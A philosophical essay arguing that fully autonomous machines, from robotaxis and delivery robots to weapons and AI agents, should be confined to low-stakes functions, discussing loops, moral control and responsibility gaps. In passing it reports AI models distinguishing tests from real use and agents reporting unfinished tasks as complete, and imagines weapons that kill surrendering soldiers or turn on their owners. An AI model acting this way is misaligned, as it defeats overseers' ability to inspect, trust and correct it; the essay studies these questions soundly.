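# Fully autonomous systems and the loss of human moral control: the case for limiting them to low-stakes functions

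## The argument and the terms it uses

A fully autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions with no human approving them or able to stop them in time. Such systems can be ordinary software. The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, lists programs that trade shares in milliseconds, make cars swerve to avoid a collision and impose fines, all without direct human intervention.

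Critics of full autonomy ask who, if anyone, makes the moral choices in what these machines do. They argue that designers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet and that its supervisors are often too slow to correct it, so society should limit full autonomy to tasks in which the worst possible mistake is small. Defenders answer that human operators also make terrible mistakes and that too strict a limit would lead to deaths. Some of the disagreement arises because engineers, soldiers and philosophers use certain words differently.

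### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses something, selects a response and acts. If a car detects a stopped lorry ahead and sounds an alarm, but brakes only when the driver presses the pedal, the human is "in the loop", because a person must approve the action before it happens. If the car brakes by itself while a person watches the video feed remotely and can override it, the human is "on the loop". If there is no driver or remote monitor, and people find out only afterwards whether the car braked, the human is "out of the loop".

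Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gave definitions of this kind for the military debate, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes much the same usage among lawyers. However, DiNapoli takes "off" or "out of" the loop to mean that humans are absent, while Scharre and Horowitz take it to mean that humans are unable to intervene. A monitor who is awake and at the desk, but who receives the picture half a second after the car needed to brake, is on the loop by DiNapoli's definition and out of it by Scharre and Horowitz's. The critics' argument is about the power to stop an action, so Scharre and Horowitz's definition suits it better. That power depends on the time to intervene, meaning the interval between the first visible sign of an error and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm.

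Driverless taxis show how easily a job title can mislead about whether a human is in the loop. Waymo, which runs the taxis in several American cities, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests from the car's software, which can reject their answers. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Sending a picture and receiving a command would therefore take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, not counting the person's reaction time, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers four to seven metres in that time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers from seven companies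 and finds that remote staff generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration, although Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. So when a robotaxi brakes for a lorry, the human is normally out of the loop, even though the company employs remote assistance staff.

A system can also act without human approval when a person is in the driving seat. Automatic emergency braking does this briefly. The engineering body SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), does not count such interventions as driving automation, because they leave the driver's role unchanged. That is a sensible way to classify cars, but it does not depend on whether a person approved the braking.

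The labels therefore apply to functions, and several can apply to one machine at once. A passenger chooses where the taxi goes but not when it brakes. In a military example from *Principles into Practice*, a pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches a missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar and steers itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. The critics' argument concerns whether a human is in the loop for the last selection before harm, such as which object the missile steers into or whether the brakes engage.

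### Two meanings of autonomy

In philosophy, autonomy is self-government. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies describes it as the capacity of human persons to choose norms and goals for themselves, and considers the word "somewhat of a misnomer" for artefacts, however advanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes a stronger notion of autonomy, which is the basis for responsibility and personhood, from a weaker, technical one, in which a system is autonomous to some degree relative to some human's control. Engineers also have doubts about the word, and "autonomous" was deprecated in the driving standard by the time of SAE Update (2022).

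In their argument, the critics use "autonomy" only in the technical sense, to describe how people have arranged a system's supervision. The term implies little about how clever the system is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts software agents into five levels by the role left to the user, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A program that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while the makers of a far more capable agent may require it to get approval before every step. Limiting autonomy is therefore a practical option, because makers can require supervision of a capable system without reducing its capability.

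Someone who confuses the two senses of "autonomous" may hear that "the autonomous system chose to brake" and suppose that the system could have weighed the reasons and could now answer for the choice. In the technical sense, the sentence means only that no human made the choice at that moment.

### Moral control, cases and stakes

Critics fear the loss of moral control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, adapt this idea from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza and divide it into two abilities, being receptive to moral reasons in thought and reactive to them in action. A driver who notices a child near the kerb, understands why the child matters more than arriving on time, and slows down has used both. A drunk driver may care just as much about the child and still be poor at both. On this account, autonomous machines have "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers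 and regulators, but no "operators" who contribute directly to each act. A control gap arises when a machine's control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. One remedy they consider is meaningful human control, a standard that ties a system's behaviour to human reasons and to a person who understands it.

Designers could in principle exercise moral control in advance by deciding how the machine should treat each kind of case. How well this works depends on the number of cases. An input is anything that reaches the machine from outside, such as a temperature, a camera image or a typed command. An internal state is anything the machine holds at that moment, such as a stored setting, a record of earlier readings or a worn relay.

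A simple thermostat has one input, the room temperature, and one relevant internal state, whether the boiler is on. Suppose it turns the boiler on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and leaves it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees, the boiler may then be on or off, depending on whether it was already running. Three temperature bands and two boiler states make six combinations, and a designer can check them all by hand.

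At the other end is a weapon that can "select and engage targets without human intervention". *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, finds that the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross share this definition. The weapon's inputs may include radar and video. A picture of only 100 black-or-white dots can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup>, and a real camera captures far more detail many times a second. The weapon's internal state includes the objects it is tracking, its stored target descriptions and any damage to its sensors.

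Designers group such cases into kinds and fix a response for each kind, rather than considering every case individually. For example, a rule against firing on anything that bears a red cross covers many different pictures. But the kinds may not capture everything that matters morally, such as a soldier surrendering by waving a shirt because he has no white flag. An unanticipated case is a combination of outside input and internal state that nobody considered during design or testing.

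Stakes are separate from autonomy. They measure how bad the worst credible outcome is, counting its severity, whether people can reverse it, and how many it affects. Scharre and Horowitz compare a land mine with a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches and leave the human out of the loop once activated, yet their risks are very different. A low-stakes function is a task whose worst credible error is small, reversible and contained, even if the machine repeats it before anyone notices. The condition about repetition excludes some tasks in which a single error would be minor. If one thermostat shuts off the heating, it spoils an evening, but the same fault in a software update for a million homes could kill people during a hard frost.

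### The five steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Designers cannot anticipate every combination of input and internal state.
2. So in an unanticipated case, either the designers fixed the moral choice beforehand, through some general rule or training method, or nobody made it.
3. Operators often cannot intervene in time.
4. In some functions, the worst result is catastrophic.
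5. So people should confine full autonomy to low-stakes functions.

Step 2 leaves out the possibility that the machine made the moral choice itself. The critics must hold that machines lack moral control, and most of the literature agrees. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt this majority view as a working hypothesis and cite philosophers on the other side. The assumption is very easy to grant for a thermostat but less so for a language model that can fluently describe the moral considerations in a case, although describing reasons is not the same as acting on them reliably.

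Steps 2 and 3 concern two different losses of control, and each can occur without the other. Suppose a driverless taxi stops across the exit of a fire station, in a layout that no designer considered. Control at the design stage has failed, but if no fire engine needs to leave for ten minutes, a remote worker has time to get the car moved. Now suppose a child runs into the road. After careful thought, the designers chose full braking for this case, accepting some risk to the car behind. This time the vehicle behind is a motorcycle, very close, and a person watching might have judged differently, but the event is over in a second, too fast for anyone to revise the designers' choice. The two failures need different remedies, such as more testing to improve the designers' foresight and a faster video link to help a remote worker act sooner. Human moral judgement cannot affect the act when a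 case is both unanticipated and too fast for anyone to stop.

Step 3 matters mainly for systems that officially have a supervisor, since a fully autonomous system by definition has nobody positioned to stop it in time. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that could fire by themselves under human supervision, for use against attacks that arrive too fast for a human to respond. The supervisor of such a weapon might be able to prevent later shots but could hardly prevent the first. If step 3 is right, many systems that people describe as supervised are fully autonomous for the actions that matter most.

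The argument does not require a machine to be malicious, conscious or even intelligent. A land mine has no goals and fits all five steps. The first four steps require only that unforeseen cases arise, that some of them unfold quickly, and that the worst are very bad. They do not require machines to fail often, or more often than people do.

Each step needs different evidence. Step 1 depends on how many cases tests can cover and what a proof can rule out, which are questions for engineers and mathematicians. For current AI models, the trend favours the critics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise conclude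 that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Step 2 is mostly philosophical, since no experiment can settle whether a rule an engineer wrote in March amounts to a moral choice about a death in November. Experiments on human supervisors test step 3, and accident investigations bear on both foresight and timing. Evidence on step 4 comes from hazard analysis and the record of deployed systems, examined one function at a time.

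The move from step 4 to step 5 looks like the weakest part of the argument. The possibility of a catastrophe does not by itself justify a limit, because the alternative to the machine is usually a person, and people are dangerous too. Human driving kills about a million people a year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone who would keep driverless cars off the road because of their worst case has to explain why that case outweighs the deaths the cars might prevent.

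Software agents now do a lot of work unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data up to early 2026, found that 73% of agents' actions through the company's public interface appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company later replaced the user's approval of each action with an automated check as the standard setting in its programming agent. Users had been approving 97% of requests. The company still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. By November it also offered developers a guide, *Building always-on agents* (2026), which covers agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) covers automating tasks that take days or weeks.

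## Philosophical arguments that the programmer makes the moral choice in advance

People often say that the programmers of a fully autonomous system made its moral choices in advance. Critics of such systems need only the weaker claim that, in an unanticipated case, either the designers fixed the choice in advance or nobody made it. The difference between these two possibilities matters a great deal, but people can describe either one by saying that the system was "programmed".

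### What the designers chose

A knee-high delivery robot carrying groceries along a pavement without human supervision might turn a corner and encounter a person lying across its path.

In one version of the story, the designers discussed this case. They knew that someone on the ground might be drunk, asleep or having a heart attack, and that the robot could not distinguish between these. They decided that it should stop two metres away, ask aloud whether the person needs help and call an ambulance if there is no answer, even though some crews would make unnecessary trips. The designers made this choice in advance in the full sense, because anyone can ask them for their reasons, and those reasons concern the person on the pavement.

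Now suppose the designers never thought of a person lying in the robot's way. They wrote a rule with bins and fallen branches in mind, telling the robot to go round any obstacle that is not moving and has a 70-centimetre gap beside it. The robot goes round the person and delivers the groceries. The designers chose the rule and chose to let it apply to whatever the robot met, but they had weighed only a late delivery against a scratched wheel. Cruise's robotaxi, which had a general rule to pull over after a collision, is a real example. Designers who expected to have missed something might write a more careful rule, telling the robot to stop and call a human whenever it cannot identify an obstacle. Even without thinking of a person lying down, they would have considered what the robot should do in situations they had not foreseen.

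Finally, suppose the robot has no rule about obstacles. The company trained it on recordings of people steering it remotely, rewarding punctual delivery and penalising collisions. The robot squeezes past the person's feet. Perhaps some recordings came from a street full of bars, where the operators got used to steering round sleeping drunks. The engineers chose the recordings, the rewards and the tests, and a manager chose to release the robot, but nobody decided that it should leave an injured person behind.

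Learned behaviour can differ from what the designers wanted even when they had a clear rule in mind. In a paper on whether autonomous weapons can follow the law, Schieman considers a machine that learns the laws of war from a large body of data, much as ChatGPT learned language. Such a machine would not learn that targeting civilians is always illegal, but at best something very similar, perhaps that it is illegal other things being equal. The moral difference is vast. Because engineers cannot see how the trained model produces its outputs, they can never be confident which rule it has learned.

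The claim that the programmer made the moral choice in advance is accurate if the designers considered the case. It is misleading if a rule happens to cover the case, and false for much learned behaviour.

Saying that the machine chose instead of the programmer would not help. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks that talk of "decision making" is out of place for autonomous weapons, and that the moral objection to machine killing wrongly assumes that they decide. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) disputes his view, replying that these machines deserve scrutiny anyway because they change what the human decision-makers do. That seems right, because if Heller is correct that the weapon decides nothing, it becomes more important to find out whether any human made the decision.

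### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that an autonomous weapon is unacceptable whether or not it can think for itself. His argument depends on the difference between technical and philosophical autonomy. In his view, a machine is philosophically autonomous only if it can reflect on its own principles and reject them.

To govern a weapon that is autonomous only in the technical sense entirely by rules, programmers would need to foresee every type of situation it might meet and the right response to each, which Bellaby thinks is well beyond anyone. They would also have to pick an ethical theory. Kant's absolute prohibitions, the utilitarian weighing of harms and benefits, and the just war tradition prescribe different actions, so picking one is already a moral choice that somebody has to answer for. Machine learning removes the need to foresee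 everything, because the weapon extrapolates from examples to cases its rules don't cover. But an extrapolation is a best guess, and it gets worse as the situation becomes less like the examples. The weapon still cannot reject what its makers gave it, so Bellaby holds that responsibility stays with humans, chiefly commanders and politicians. Yet when the weapon acts, they can neither control the particular act nor reasonably expect to predict it.

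Bellaby thinks a weapon with real autonomy, if engineers could build one, would have to be able to question everything, including the value of human life compared with that of other species and the importance of the state that built it. It would have no natural attachment to its own side. If it started from a right to life and applied it impartially, it might conclude that killing its owners would do less harm overall, so no army could rely on it.

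The first half of the dilemma is stronger because it describes quite well what happens when a learned system meets a case that nobody considered. Someone can be responsible for something they cannot control at the time, as a dog owner can be for a dog, but that is a poor position to put anyone in when the result may be a massacre.

The second half of the argument sets too high a standard for autonomy. Bellaby requires the machine to be able to revise even the principles by which it revises its principles, without end, which no human does. He points out that a soldier can and should refuse an unjustified order, but soldiers do this without reconsidering whether human life matters. Their ability to refuse makes them somewhat unpredictable, and armies still employ them. A machine might similarly hold some principles fixed and refuse certain orders because of them. Bellaby's argument does not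 rule out such a machine, though anyone who wanted to use it would have to show that it refuses the right orders.

### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that better engineering could never give a weapon moral judgement. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out their argument in three lines:

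1. For a machine to exercise moral judgement, someone must be able to codify that judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So no machine can exercise it.

The second premise has a long history. John McDowell, following Aristotle, wrote in 1979 that even the subtlest set of rules would eventually meet a case where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The delivery robot's rule about stopping two metres away works well until the robot blocks paramedics on a narrow pavement. The designers can add an exception for paramedics, but the robot may then block a doctor in ordinary clothes. On McDowell's view, the designers would never finish adding such exceptions.

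Jonathan Dancy holds that the same fact can be a reason to do something in one situation and a reason not to do it in another. For example, if someone is lying still on a city pavement, that is a reason to approach and ask questions, but on a beach it is a reason to leave them alone.

The problem is the first premise. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defended it only briefly, arguing that robots run on step-by-step instructions, and Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that machine learning gets round this limitation. A programmer can tell a machine how to find patterns in a large set of sample cases without stating any moral principle. Since then, language models have learned to write fluent English, although no linguist has written down all its rules. A machine can therefore learn a skill whose rules nobody has fully written down, though this does not prove that it could learn moral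 judgement in the same way.

Machine learning weakens the argument that machines must lack moral judgement, but it also makes it more likely that no human judged the case in advance. A learned system does not need the list, so nobody writes one. Whether a trained weapon responds well or badly to a surrendering soldier waving a shirt, its designers did not decide that response.

The quality of the learned judgement remains an empirical question. A 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, cited in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), found that language models did well on neatly presented ethical puzzles but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features from a noisy description. Models have improved a lot since that test, so the gap may have narrowed. This kind of gap is worrying, though, because a robot on a pavement receives no tidy description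 that singles out the person on the ground as morally relevant.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would hold even if machines always gave the right answer. They argue that anyone who takes life in war must act for the right reasons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their example of a sociopathic soldier who cares nothing for his victims' suffering and obeys all the rules about sparing civilians only because he likes following orders. If it is wrong to send him to war, they argue, it is also wrong to send a machine, which cannot act for moral reasons at all.

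The example is uncomfortable, but it is less clear how much that discomfort should count. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical case in which a conscientious soldier selects the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine does so 5% of the time. Insisting on the soldier for the sake of better motives would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong people in every 100 engagements. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh their objection.

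Dombrovszki adds that the objection applies equally to driverless cars, which may have to make life-and-death decisions but which few people want to ban on these grounds. In the abstract of a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a human kills him. The argument from right reasons probably gives a modest reason against delegating such acts, but it could not support a general limit on autonomy by itself.

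### Programming a machine to do what a person may not

Even where the designers did consider a case, their choice differs from that of someone on the spot. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue against what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the view that a machine should do whatever a good person would do in its place. A programmer who sets a car to brake hard for pedestrians gives it a disposition to brake, rather than braking herself. The car may never use that disposition or may use it hundreds of times. Creating a disposition can have effects of its own, and the programmer creates it before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

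Their example of such effects is a police force that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. The robots respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which will probably kill the hostages too. If every would-be kidnapper knows this, there may never be a kidnapping, so it could be permissible to program the robots that way. It would still be wrong for an officer to order such an attack on a room with real hostages.

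The example about ignorance is more carefully constructed. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious with the same disease. Their blood types are A, B and AB, respectively. The disease will soon enter one of three equally likely stages, also called A, B and AB, and the stage will be the same for all three patients. Each stage spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug reverses this, saving the two who would have died and killing the third. The doctor must give it to all three patients or to none.

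Suppose the doctor waits and learns that the disease is in stage A. Giving the drug now means knowingly killing Ali, who would have been fine, to save the other two, and most people would refuse to do that. But suppose she must instead program a medical robot before the stage is known, and cannot change its instructions later. At that point, the drug lowers each patient's chance of dying from two in three to one in three, so it seems permissible to program the robot to give it. The robot will then give the drug even once the stage is known, when it would be wrong for the doctor to give it herself.

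Johann Frick has proposed a test that would forbid this, because it requires every stage of a procedure, including stages that a machine carries out, to be justifiable to each person at the time it happens. Francis and Karhu reply that only human actions need justifying, and no human acts when the drug goes in. This is a fair reply to Frick, but the absence of a human act is also what worries the critics, because the programming has removed the moment when somebody would have had to look at Ali and decide.

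Another difficulty is that if a nurse can still switch off the robot once the stage is known, it seems she should, and then the programming was pointless. One of Francis and Karhu's answers is to limit their claim to cases where nobody can interfere later. The benefit to the patients then depends on keeping humans out of the loop, so full autonomy would sometimes be morally useful, contrary to what the critics suppose.

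However, the medical example works because the designers know the three stages, the odds and what the drug does, so they can work out each patient's risk. In an unanticipated case, nobody has worked out anyone's risk, so nobody can say that the machine's behaviour was a good bet for the person it harmed. The hostage example has a similar weakness, since it is attractive only if the robots never mistake a noisy party for a kidnapping. Francis and Karhu acknowledge this in a parallel example, a device that destroys the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons, by stipulating that there is no chance of a mishap.

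They also argue that rare cases still matter when many cars are sold. Suppose each car has a 0.01% chance of ever meeting a collision in which it must choose between respecting someone's rights and saving more people. A designer might reasonably ignore that risk for a single car, but a company that sells 100,000 cars should expect about ten such collisions. The chance that none of the cars meets one is 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 0.0045%. Whoever sets the cars' response, or leaves it to chance, does so for all ten collisions at once.

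The philosopher Linda Eggert considers the same gap between designer and machine from the victim's perspective. Normally, if I have a right that you not run me over, you have a duty not to do it. A driverless car has no duties. If it kills a pedestrian and no human breached a duty either, it is hard to explain how anyone violated the pedestrian's rights. Yet the death differs from a death by lightning because people built the car and put it on the road.

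Eggert finds it an unsatisfying solution to program the car to behave as if it had duties, because a moral agent has to notice what matters in a situation, reason about it and care about getting it right. She suggests that "autonomising" a harm may be a way of bringing it about that is distinct from both doing and allowing it.

In Eggert's view, the rules for machines may need to be stricter than the rules for people. A driver is allowed to save her own life rather than the lives of five strangers. A state that regulates the software in every car has to value its citizens equally, so it might have to forbid cars from favouring their passengers. A terrified soldier who kills a civilian may have an excuse, but a weapon cannot have one because it feels no terror. Francis and Karhu's examples point towards looser rules for machines and Eggert's mostly towards stricter ones, but on both accounts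 designers cannot decide what to program just by imagining themselves in the machine's place.

Eggert thinks people's interest in having a fellow human decide might be decisive in criminal sentencing, but gives no reason to keep humans sorting recycling. This fits the critics' proposal fairly well, although in sentencing it matters who decides, as well as how bad a mistake would be.

### Laws and protocols also decide in advance

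People regularly decide things in advance, often because they distrust decisions made on the spot. A parliament sets the penalty for burglary before any particular case arises. A hospital writes its resuscitation protocol when staff have time to study the trial results, so that a tired doctor need not work it out during the night. An army sets rules for when a sentry may fire because a frightened sentry is a poor judge of that. Those who write such rules cannot foresee every case, but they can take advice, debate the rules and publish them, so that the people who live under them know what to expect. If fixing a response in advance meant giving up moral control, the rule of law would be morally objectionable for the same reason.

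MacIntosh (2016) argues that the values behind the rule of law favour automating it. We have to take human officials as they are, biases included, but we could make robots into what MacIntosh calls "unbiased engines of legal purpose". He applies this argument to fire-and-forget weapons, which need no human judgement after launch. Critics of these weapons correctly point out that the moment before impact is the last chance to reconsider, but a person could also panic or take revenge at that moment, so a decision made calmly the day before may well be better.

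I think this objection defeats the simple version of the critics' claim. A moral choice is not flawed merely because somebody made it early. If the designers of the delivery robot thought hard about people lying on pavements, their decision is probably better than a hurried courier's.

The best answer to the objection is that the people who carry out rules can refuse to apply them. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes an experienced nurse whose chief physician has ordered medication for an unwilling patient. The nurse knows that the patient can do without the drug and refuses to force it on them. The physician decided in advance, but someone who could see the patient still had to carry out the order.

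Baum and colleagues explain that when a manager delegates work to an employee, the instructions are always incomplete. The employee fills the gaps from training, years in the organisation and conversation, and the manager can ask, "do you see why this matters?" and judge the answer. An AI agent has no such background, and talking to it does not reliably change how it will behave. The programmer of a fully autonomous system therefore cannot safely leave gaps in the instructions, as the author of a hospital protocol can.

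This answer has limits too. Nurses sometimes override a protocol and kill the patient, and Schieman notes that even human soldiers, who are flexible, find it hard to follow the laws of war. Some rules also work well with no human discretion at the time. If a speed camera automatically fined a driver who was rushing a dying child to hospital, the driver could appeal and get the money back, so human judgement would still do some good at a later stage. An appeal cannot undo a missile strike. The objection therefore succeeds where the designers considered the case or someone can put the mistake right afterwards, but not where nobody considered the case, nobody is there to notice and the harm is permanent.

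### Oversight before the agent acts

People can decide in advance well or badly, and Baum and colleagues give the most detailed account of what doing so well would require for AI agents. Their example is a secretary agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If the head of the group approved each action, she might as well do the work herself.

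Over one week, the agent declines several meetings. Each refusal makes sense because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time, so most of the refusals go to students. This would dismay the head of the group, who cares a lot about mentoring. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time for a sensible reason, until confidential work has spread further than she would ever have allowed. No single action was clearly wrong, so someone who checked them one by one could have approved them all.

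The remedy is for her to write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda before the agent starts. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then lets the agent work, reads what it did and revises the agenda. After the first week, she might realize that she had never written down how much student supervision matters, because she had never needed to. She does not have to foresee everything, provided that she keeps checking what the agent does.

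This arrangement gives her real control only if the system meets three conditions:

- She must be able to state her instructions as reasons, with room for exceptions. "Decline media requests" should give way when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. A closed list of rules fails this condition even if it happens to produce the right behaviour.
- She must be able to inspect the agent's conduct against those reasons, across many actions as well as one at a time. A million machine-readable justifications that no human could read would not count.
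- She must be able to modify particular considerations and have the change take effect promptly. If every correction required retraining the whole model, the agent would go on turning students away in the meantime.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if effective oversight of high-risk agents needs these conditions and current systems cannot meet them, people should put off deployment until the systems can, rather than lower the standard. They think the record so far suggests that current systems fall short. They cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported unfinished tasks as complete, which directly defeats inspection. They also admit that a company could appear to comply by having an impressive agenda and holding regular reviews that change nothing.

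The account improves on simply claiming that the programmer chose in advance, because it specifies what someone must do for the choice to be theirs. It also keeps a human available, since the agenda includes rules for when the agent must stop and ask. Its main weakness is that the overseer learns largely from mistakes. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulation first, which would catch some problems, but a simulation may leave out a case that nobody thought of.

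A weekly review might show that the delivery robot had steered round four people lying on the ground. The company could then instruct it that such a person may need help, and its behaviour would from then on reflect a choice somebody had made. The four people would have had to wait for a passer-by. A similar review of an autonomous weapon might show that it had killed four people who were trying to surrender. Learning by inspection is therefore reasonable for a secretary but terrible for a weapon, even if both systems meet all three conditions.

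## Philosophical arguments about who answers for a machine nobody controls

When a machine harms someone in a situation nobody considered, and nobody could have stopped it in time, it is hard to say who should answer for the harm. Some philosophers think blame can be fitting in such a case even though no human fairly deserves it, and they call this a responsibility gap. Others think there are no such gaps, and that the real problem is a machine that doesn't control its own behaviour well enough for the job. The two groups would set the limit on full autonomy in different places.

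### Matthias on learning machines

The term goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which compared learning machines with ordinary ones. Matthias assumed that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. Operators of ordinary machines can meet this standard because a manual, written or unwritten, describes what to expect. Someone who lights a candle and burns down the house is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because nobody expects candles to explode.

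Matthias then imagined a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and steers around anything that looks like the difficult ones. The vehicle drives into a hole. The technician on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on pictures it had gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but nobody can use the proof to predict who will have a long wait before then. The manufacturer also cannot remove all the errors, because the lift learns by making them.

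His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can foresee and control it.
2. The maker of a machine that learns in use cannot foresee or control what it will do after it has learned.
3. The operator cannot do so either, and often cannot supervise it, because the machine is too fast or has information that she lacks.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.
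5. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias rejected giving up the machines as "not a realistic option" because simpler programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose diseases. He wanted to find some way for moral practice and the law to deal with the gap. Critics of full autonomy who cite him accept his dilemma but choose the option he rejected.

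The weak point in Matthias's argument is how much foresight it requires for blame. Matthias also discussed AIBO, a robot dog that Sony had sold since 1999. He imagined an advanced version that adjusts its gait, discovers that galloping saves battery, and runs into a small child in the family's flat. A competent engineer could predict that a robot free to change its gait might start running and hit a child, although nobody at the company could have predicted that this dog would injure this child. That general foresight is usually enough for blame. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame even without knowing which child will pick it up. Matthias partly conceded the point in a footnote, which said that a company might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he treated that as a different matter.

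His medical example has a similar problem. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no pathologist, and its makers have set it to risk false alarms rather than miss tumours. Matthias concluded that the programmer is not responsible when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. The programmer may not deserve blame, but he chose that trade-off on purpose and could explain it to the patient.

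Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the conditions of knowledge and control a red herring, citing evidence from the cognitive sciences that individual humans have very similar trouble knowing and controlling what they do. If so, a standard strict enough to excuse the makers of learning machines would also excuse much ordinary human wrongdoing.

### Sparrow's search for a culprit

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would require too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considered who should be charged when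 a machine does it.

Sparrow first ruled out the programmers, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thought blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

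Armies would prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepted this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and thought the cruise missiles and torpedoes of his day raised no new problem. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish her for its choices.

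The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages or destroy it, but Sparrow held that punishment requires the offender to suffer, in a way that would leave us owing it something if it turned out to be innocent. Depriving a robot of oil would not satisfy a grieving relative. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in the required way, it would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would still mean the death of a person.

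Sparrow also needed the premise that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. He thought an army owes its enemies at least this much respect, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. If nobody were responsible, prosecutors would have nobody to charge, and the laws of war would lose much of their force. He accepted that an occasional accident might have no culprit, but he did not accept a weapon whose killings typically have none. He therefore concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

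A rule that a human must approve every attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubted it would last. Battles were getting faster, and an enemy could jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software to tell friend from foe.

Much of this argument depends on the philosophical sense of autonomy, which is self-government. Others are plausibly not responsible for what a self-governing agent does, but it does not follow that nobody is responsible for a machine that only lacks a supervisor. Sparrow was aware of this and expected future weapons to fall between the two, like child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to blame.

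The comparison with child soldiers may weaken his argument. Using children under fifteen to fight is itself a war crime, so a court can convict a commander for giving a gun to someone unfit to carry it, without proof that he controlled each shot. A court could treat an officer who deploys an unfit weapon in much the same way.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for humans to remain responsible for a machine that acts by itself.

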